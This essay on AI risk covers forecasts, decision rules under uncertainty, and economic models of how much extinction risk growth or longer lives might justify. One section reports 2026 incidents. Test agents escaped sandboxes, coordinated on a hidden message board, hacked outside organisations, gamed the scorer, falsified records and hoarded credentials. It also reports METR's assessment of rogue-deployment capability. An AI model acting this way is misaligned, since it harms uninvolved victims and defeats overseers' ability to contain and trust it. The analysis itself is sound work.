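How fast AI will advance is also a separate question from how dangerous it will be. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about what it would do. A person can expect superintelligence next year and believe it will be easy to control, as some company leaders do. Hinton was wrong about how quickly hospitals would replace radiologists, but that error is little evidence of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

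Optimists and pessimists on the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* agreed that fast AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe by leaving society less time to adapt. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical work.

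Someone who accepts those figures, a 10% risk if progress is fast and 2% if it is not, should become more worried on learning that progress is fast. If these are the only two possible futures, a person who gives the fast one a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 4%, and a person who gives it a 75% chance should put it at 8%. No event has yet tested the 2% and 10% figures. The forecasters' poor record on speed is a reason to revise the estimated chance of fast progress, but not the risk in either future.

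The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Yet the public was less hopeful about AI overall. In the spring survey, 42% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with about 70% of superforecasters. The public's greater pessimism therefore does not seem to come from thinking such disasters more likely.

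### Systems that acted against their developers' intentions

The most serious case a company has disclosed is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Without being told to, agents stuck on the hard tasks created an unauthorised message board, found ways onto the internet, and broke into other organisations' systems to look for answers.

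OpenAI was slow to react. In late May, some of its staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. They cleaned up the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents rebuilt their message board within days.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately and took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the answers but feared that the scorer would reject them for cheating.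 According to OpenAI, the scorer never checked for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some agents read the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Another paused, reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission. The investigators also found agents trying to falsify records of what they had done, mostly to get past the scorer, but saw few signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

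Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions that a day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing a different model that got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online. The rate was about one run in 23,500, which still leads to real break-ins when a company runs this many tests. The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

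The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet and noted that its plan would be wrong if so, but then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

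METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, access to their best internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it hard to shut down.

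METR's access came with conditions. Any company could have withdrawn from the spring exercise without anyone announcing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could also have vetoed a later review of its risk report, though it removed nothing. Any bias from these arrangements probably made the published findings milder.

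### How a sceptic can read the incidents

On a milder reading, the agents followed the instructions they were given in the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic told models to break into computers, removed the usual safeguards, and failed to seal the test environments properly. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no model pursuing a goal of its own.

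This reading fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models were mistaken about where they were, and the mistake came from Anthropic. OpenAI's agents got around barriers that the company had set up deliberately, and some of them wrote that they were probably exceeding their task. The absence of malice is also weak reassurance, because Yudkowsky and Soares fear harm as a side effect, and the agents attacked Hugging Face as a side effect of trying to pass a test.

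The same models' behaviour under normal conditions gives sceptics better evidence. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, although it thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

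A 100-fold reduction matters a great deal to users of these products. But it comes from safeguards OpenAI put around the model, so it is stronger evidence that people can restrain the model than that training gave it good aims. It also depends on OpenAI applying those safeguards everywhere, which it had not done.

The incidents make safety tests harder to interpret. The test model that Amodei described behaved worse when it took a situation to be real, but the models in Anthropic's incidents did harm because they mistook real systems for a test. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how the model interprets its situation.

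The law is also unsettled about what counts as "only a test". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

### Predictions that events have tested

People worried about strong AI predicted some of the behaviour later seen in AI systems. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already arguing that resources help with nearly every goal. OpenAI has since found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group.

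The attack also fits the institute's claim that a system can resist shutdown without a survival instinct. Some agents showed no attachment to staying switched on and volunteered to end their own runs, which served the group's aim by letting the others learn how the scorer reacted. The attack did not clearly test the more worrying half of the claim, that a system will resist shutdown when shutdown would defeat its aim.

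The boat that went in circles also proved to be a good warning. OpenAI cites it in its report as an early example of cheating for reward, and says that the cheating has become more complex as models have become more capable. Mueller answered that people can reprogram such a machine. He was right that developers could still intervene, since OpenAI stopped the model and changed its training, but they did so after the damage.

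Events partly supported the sceptics who trusted in countermeasures. Yann LeCun expected good AI systems to keep rogue ones in check. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It improved its monitoring after studying the attack, and estimates that the system in place by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Robin Hanson expected companies to find faults by testing because they would bear most of the losses, but in this case the tests themselves caused the harm, which fell partly on outsiders.

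Sceptics' predictions about the pace of AI have mostly failed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". The most alarming timetables have also failed. Nothing close to an existential catastrophe has occurred, but few people on either side expected one by 2026, so its absence does little to show which side is right.

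The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said they would be more worried if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. METR's spring report partly met this condition, because it found that agents could plausibly start running without permission but could not withstand a determined effort to stop them. METR expected agents to become substantially harder to stop within months and planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

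## Deciding when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

METR can test what AI agents do today, but nobody can measure how often superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Insurers can price fire policies because thousands of houses burn down every year, while a government deciding about strong AI has only arguments, analogies and expert estimates that range from about zero to 99%. It still has to act on them, since letting companies continue developing AI is also a decision.

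### Two opposite errors

Some people reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. He points out that when printing began, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring, which included both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated but coherent future.

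Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would know almost nothing about it, but that would not be a reason to relax. He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates.

The first argument is that the chance of extinction must be very low because no invention has ever wiped out humanity. Alexander answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which would suggest a chance near 100%. The second is that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of, say, a hundred possible outcomes. But if an alien ship were approaching Earth, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and adding more possibilities to the list would lower the estimated chance of an attack without giving us any new information about the ship.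 The third is that an unproven danger has zero probability. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule of giving a statement a 50% chance under total uncertainty has a similar flaw. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50%, although at most one of them can be true. Ignorance alone does not justify any particular probability, low or high. Alexander bases his 33% estimate on his view of the arguments, so Cowen would have to answer those arguments to show that it is too high.

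Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander does not address. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so things cannot stay as they are. If Americans refuse AI, they will face the upheaval without its benefits, and perhaps with China in the lead. This is a reason to think a pause would be harmful or dangerous, not that AI is safe. It is also hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism, since someone who cannot foresee a future with strong AI presumably cannot foresee one without it. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* adds that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

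The opposite error is to conclude that we must stop anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. By that reasoning, Edward Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere would have been decisive even after his colleagues calculated that it would not happen. The same reasoning would also require us to build strong AI, because a plague could conceivably kill everyone if we didn't have an AI that could stop it.

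*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) argues that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". But a 30% risk is also far from certain, and governments restrict people's freedom over much smaller risks.

### Who has to prove what

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio puts the burden of proof on people who say there is no danger. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that there is a plausible case that superintelligence would be dangerous, that the possible loss includes everyone's life, and that nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. He concludes that we should have "very strong evidence" before deciding there is nothing to worry about. Many of the reassurances he hears are intuitions without reasoning behind them.

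The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so serious. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so serious.

Price suggests commercial flying as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights. By that standard, even the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the adversarial collaboration is 12,000 times too high. But the comparison leaves out benefits, and strong AI might be worth far more than a flight. The courtroom example can also support the other side, because an accelerationist may think the needless deaths caused by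 delay are the error to avoid. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it is not enough to decide what a government should do about it.

Accelerationists reply that the burden of proof lies on whoever predicts disaster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work, make this case against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that home-made cookies a colleague brings to the office might be poisoned, but we rightly dismiss the idea unless there is specific evidence of a plot. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

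Barnett and colleagues also object to the demand for safety in advance. Cars and aeroplanes became safe because people built them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. The group expects AI to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They think developers can correct problems during that time. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, policy analyst Adam Thierer would similarly let experiments with any technology proceed unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat.

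The cookie analogy is persuasive because we know from experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of record for superintelligence. The argument about gradual improvement is better. Barnett and colleagues named cheating for reward as one of the more plausible risks eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could still correct its model afterwards.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about a new technology. That is reasonable if people can recover from the harm and apply the lesson, which they could not do after human extinction.

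### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a government can build strong AI now or wait. Building it is worth 100 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while waiting is worth a certain 20. The rule of expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building is better when

(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 1,000 > 20,

which is true if *p* is below about 7%. The government does not need an exact figure. If it thinks that *p* lies somewhere between 10% and 40%, it should wait, and if it thinks that *p* is between 1% and 5%, it should build. The difficulty comes when credible estimates fall on both sides of the line, as the 0.12% and 20% from the adversarial collaboration do.

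The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Here that means waiting, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. The rule has some appeal under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely they are.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a terrible idea for most regulation because it tends to make people worse off. But *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) allows exceptions, including Knightian uncertainty and cases in which the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable. Strong AI may well qualify. In the example, however, maximin favored waiting only because waiting was perfectly safe. If humanity could also die out while it waits, from a war or a plague that strong AI would have prevented, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin favors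 neither choice.

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version says that a lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat of serious or irreversible damage. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version also covers other threats, and it reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone whose activity creates a possible risk has to show that the activity is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version leads "in no directions at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, a ban on strong AI might delay cures that would have saved some patients, so the strong version would forbid the ban as well as the AI.

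This is a good objection to the strong version, but it is weaker against Bengio, who also appeals to precaution. He is concerned about experiments with a "non-trivial" risk of producing AI that nobody can control, and he considers what we would lose by avoiding them. He thinks it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for better control of the risk. A late cure is terrible for the people who needed it sooner, but it is not an extinction, so precaution does not forbid both options equally. Bengio still has to show that delay would reduce the danger without creating comparable dangers, and the precautionary principle cannot establish that.

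None of these rules is generally accepted for cases without probabilities. Sunstein (2024) ends *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected value has a well-known weakness when the stakes are enormous. An unarmed stranger might ask for your wallet and say that, if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. If you give him a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth, a quadrillion deaths multiplied by that chance is 1,000 expected deaths, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If that doesn't persuade you, he can name a larger number. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it wise to believe in God.

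Critics say that worry about AI relies on the trick of multiplying a tiny chance by a gigantic loss. Bengio answers that the median AI researcher puts the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%, which is not tiny, and that the case for worry does not need an infinite loss. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and even the sceptics' 0.12% gives nearly 10 million. A critic who thinks the true figure is one in a trillion needs an argument about AI that explains why nearly everyone else is so badly wrong.

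Even if a policy reduced the risk of catastrophe by only one in a million (*p* − *q* = 0.000001), it would save 8,000 lives on average. Governments already take benefits of that size seriously when they regulate cars or medicines. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

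The objection is stronger against arguments that do rely on vast numbers of future people. If someone counts 10⁴⁰ possible descendants, cutting the risk by one part in 10²⁰ outweighs the lives of everyone on Earth. Shulman and Thornley reject this as a basis for government policy because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

### Growth bought with a risk of extinction

An expected-value calculation requires comparing extinction with prosperity on a single scale. Stanford economist Charles Jones proposes a way to do this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

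Jones imagines a planner who wants the greatest expected welfare for everyone. Using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate *g*, but it also carries a hazard rate δ, the chance each year that it kills everybody if it has not already done so. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they enjoy the new standard of living forever. The planner decides only how many years' worth of AI to use.

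One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction *g*. It also costs, on average, δ times the value of a year of life. Jones writes that value as *v*, measured in years of consumption. The planner should continue as long as

δ × *v* < *g*,

and stop when *v* reaches *g*/δ. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, based on the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

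Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below the starting *v* of 6, so the planner should never start using AI. If the risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, and the planner should use AI until *v* reaches 10. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", but the example shows how much can depend on a small difference in risk.

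The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. When γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and when γ is 3, an eighth. The results for a yearly risk of 1% are very different:

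| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for continued growth. When γ is 2, welfare in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Life today scores 6 and the score can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, which is too little to justify a large risk of extinction.

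The choice of γ therefore matters as much as the risk. Jones finds that if γ is 1 or less, a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction. He calls this "unappealing" and notes that many economists use values above 1. Anyone who agrees with them and expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives has good reason to oppose development, even if the risk is only a few per cent.

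The model also suggests why reasonable people might disagree even if they agree on the size of the risk. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. Someone who consumes half the average has a *v* of 2.5 and should accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse. This may be one reason for Gallup's finding that people in rich countries tend to be more afraid of AI. Rich and poor people cannot each choose their own level of risk, however, because an extinction would kill them all.

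### Why longer lives raise the tolerable risk

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. In a second model, Jones therefore assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The risk of extinction now comes only once, when people start using the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest one-time risk the planner should accept.

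| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk is only 7.1% because greater wealth raises the score so little. An increase from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%, but ordinary growth would bring about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

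The same ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because an extra year of good life can be worth as much as the year before it, while each extra dollar is worth less as a person gets richer. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", because both change people's chances of being alive. When γ is 2 and growth is 10%, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

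This contradicts one of Bengio's replies to accelerationists. He says that a bet on quickly doubling life expectancy "is not worth much" if it puts everyone's life or freedom at risk. In Jones's model, that bet is worth taking if the risk is below about one in four. Bengio may still be right that waiting would be better, but not because the benefit is too small.

The results also depend on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1%. A planner who counts future generations could arrive at that figure. So could a planner who counts only people alive today (the person-affecting view) and discounts their future by 1% a year. One can therefore reach the 29% without valuing people who have not been born.

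Caring more about the distant future can make a planner more or less cautious about AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too.

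The 91.2% figure relies on the strong assumption that, without AI, the death rate in the model stays at 1% forever, so refusing AI means shorter lives for every future generation. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same result in 100 or 200 years, AI would only bring it forward, and the benefit would be far too small to justify such a risk. The assumption matters less to someone who counts only people alive today, since most of them would die before ordinary medicine caught up.

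### What Jones's limits leave out

Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so a 20% risk can pass his test even if a short wait would have cut it to 5%. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. If γ is 2 and AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, his formulas imply that waiting ten years, with ordinary growth and mortality in the meantime, would be better than accepting a 20% risk today, provided the wait cut the risk to about 17% or less.

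Other economists have studied delay directly. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying adoption of a powerful technology can be best if its harms are hard to reverse. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, originally contained a programming error. The version corrected in August 2025 shows that some pause is best under certain assumptions. Later papers that cite Jones, including *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), consider how fast to proceed.

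Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Jones accepts that this view could justify lower limits. His model also leaves out catastrophes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects more generally that models based on consumption or survival omit much of what makes a life good, such as agency, relationships and meaning.

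The economist Henry Thompson questions the assumption, made in models like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence would do great harm. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that even one that cared nothing for people might spare them because it wanted what they produce. If it had rivals, people could flee to one that took less. If it had no rivals but was patient, it would leave people enough to stay productive. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, cannot escape it, and cannot rely on it to care about the long term.

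Thompson gives a reason to lower δ, but his argument depends on people having something to offer. A superintelligence with good enough robots might produce more by using land and energy itself than by leaving them to people. People would also be worse off under a sensible dictator than they are now, and many would call a permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

### How much safety is worth buying

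In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop strong AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The paper begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans in effect "spent" about 4% of GDP on avoiding it by cutting back on economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year.

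How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones derives a simple formula:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones assumes, as a low guess, that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so even these cautious figures justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

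His full model gives a much larger answer. Its standard case has a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%.

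Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or about $850 a year for each American. Jones placed no value on future generations in these runs, so the results do not rely on the vast numbers that make Pascal's mugging a problem. But the percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and no data show how much safety a given amount of money would buy.

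The result supports spending on safety more directly than it supports a pause, because Jones assumes that development continues. A pause could pass the same test if giving up growth reduced the risk as effectively as safety spending would.

In 33% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones finds that people should also spend nothing if the risk in the standard case is 0.1% instead of 1%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whose 0.12% estimate covers a much longer period than Jones's decade, could accept his model and the value he places on a human life and still reasonably decline to pay.

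## The life-extension argument worked through

In Jones's model, longer lives justify much bigger risks than greater wealth does. A popular argument for faster development also appeals to longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and a superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. If it did, even a pause that went exactly as planned would result in deaths that faster development would have prevented.

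### The toll of a pause

The argument assumes that AI could speed up medicine enormously, usually on the grounds that it could do the work of many more researchers. Tens of thousands of people do top-level biomedical research today, and many useful problems have nobody working on them. If software could do the same work, hundreds of millions of copies might run at once. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 might then expect it within a few years of such software arriving.

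Clinical trials and factories would slow this down, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many researchers there are. But these bottlenecks don't reduce the delay that a pause would add. If cures take 15 years to reach patients once superintelligence exists, postponing superintelligence by ten years still postpones the cures by ten years.

When campaigners called for a moratorium in 2023, some opponents objected that the terminally ill could not wait for it to end. A person can accept this point and still want to go slowly. Someone with grandparents in their nineties may think that fast development is the grandparents' best hope of living much longer, but that the danger to everybody else is too great. Weighing that hope against the danger requires numerical estimates of both.

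Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who compared predictions of AI doom to a fear of poisoned cookies, has supplied figures for this argument. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause would lose 680 million lives, or 8.3% of the world's population, if AI could have saved them all. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 2% and the pause halves it, the expected number of lives saved, (*p* − *q*) × *L*, is 1% of about 8.2 billion, or 82 million, while the number lost, *C*, is 680 million. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lose more lives than it saved. To break even, a pause has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for every year it lasts.

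The 680 million is an upper limit, because AI would save that many lives only if it prevented every death, including those from wars and car crashes. In that total, a death at 90 also counts the same as a death at 20. That is fair only if AI would lengthen lives so much that the 90-year-old loses nearly as many years as the 20-year-old.

Barnett's calculation counts only people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites an earlier model by Damon Binder (2021) that looks at humanity's survival instead. While humanity waits, it could die out from some other cause, such as an engineered plague. Launching a superintelligence might end that danger but has its own risk, which shrinks as safety research advances. The best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in the odds of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk from other causes. If those causes carry a 0.1%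 chance of extinction each year and safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1%. A government that feared nuclear war, and put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%, would launch once the launch risk was down to about 9%.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom considers the lives of particular people rather than humanity's survival. He adopts the person-affecting view, so he gives no weight to future generations. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

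Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but it could also bring many years of better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

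The paper's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and half the population is younger than about 30. If superintelligence arrives safely, Bostrom assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, though about half would die within the first 970. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

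(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

Bostrom considers the 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent infections, accidents and suicides. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 33%. Both figures are higher if life also gets better. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year by how good it is, and if future life is twice as good as the present, the 97% rises to 98.6% and the 33% to 67%.

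The 97% is a break-even point for average lifespan, not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. At a 96% risk, the average person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but only because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years outweighs a 96% chance of dying today. Like Jones's limits, the model leaves out the option of waiting, which a heart patient would consider if a better surgeon might be available next year.

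### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model therefore lets safety improve with time. It needs four numbers:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%
- p₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- r, the rate at which safety work reduces that chance

If the risk falls each year by 10% of its current size, going from 50% to 45% to 40.5%, then r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. After a wait of t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), and the number of years a person can expect to live from today is

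E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk today is 50%. Launching now gives an expected 700 years. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 45%. Although 2.5% of people die in the meantime, the expected total rises to about 752 years. If the risk today is only 5%, launching now gives 1,330 years. Waiting a year cuts the risk by just half a percentage point while the same 2.5% die, so the total falls to about 1,305 years.

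The turning point lies where one more year of waiting gains as much as it loses. When the risk is p, the extra year adds one year of ordinary life and reduces the risk by about r × p, which is worth r × p × 1,400 years. It also means that a fraction m₀ of people die before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p, which costs m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400 years. The two are equal when the risk is

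(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

With risk falling by 10% a year, that comes to 18.6%. People should launch as soon as the risk is at or below this level. If it starts higher, the best wait is the time it takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

An initial risk of 5% is already below the threshold, so the best wait is zero. At 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and at 50% it is 9.4 years. Waiting 9.4 years in the 50% case raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

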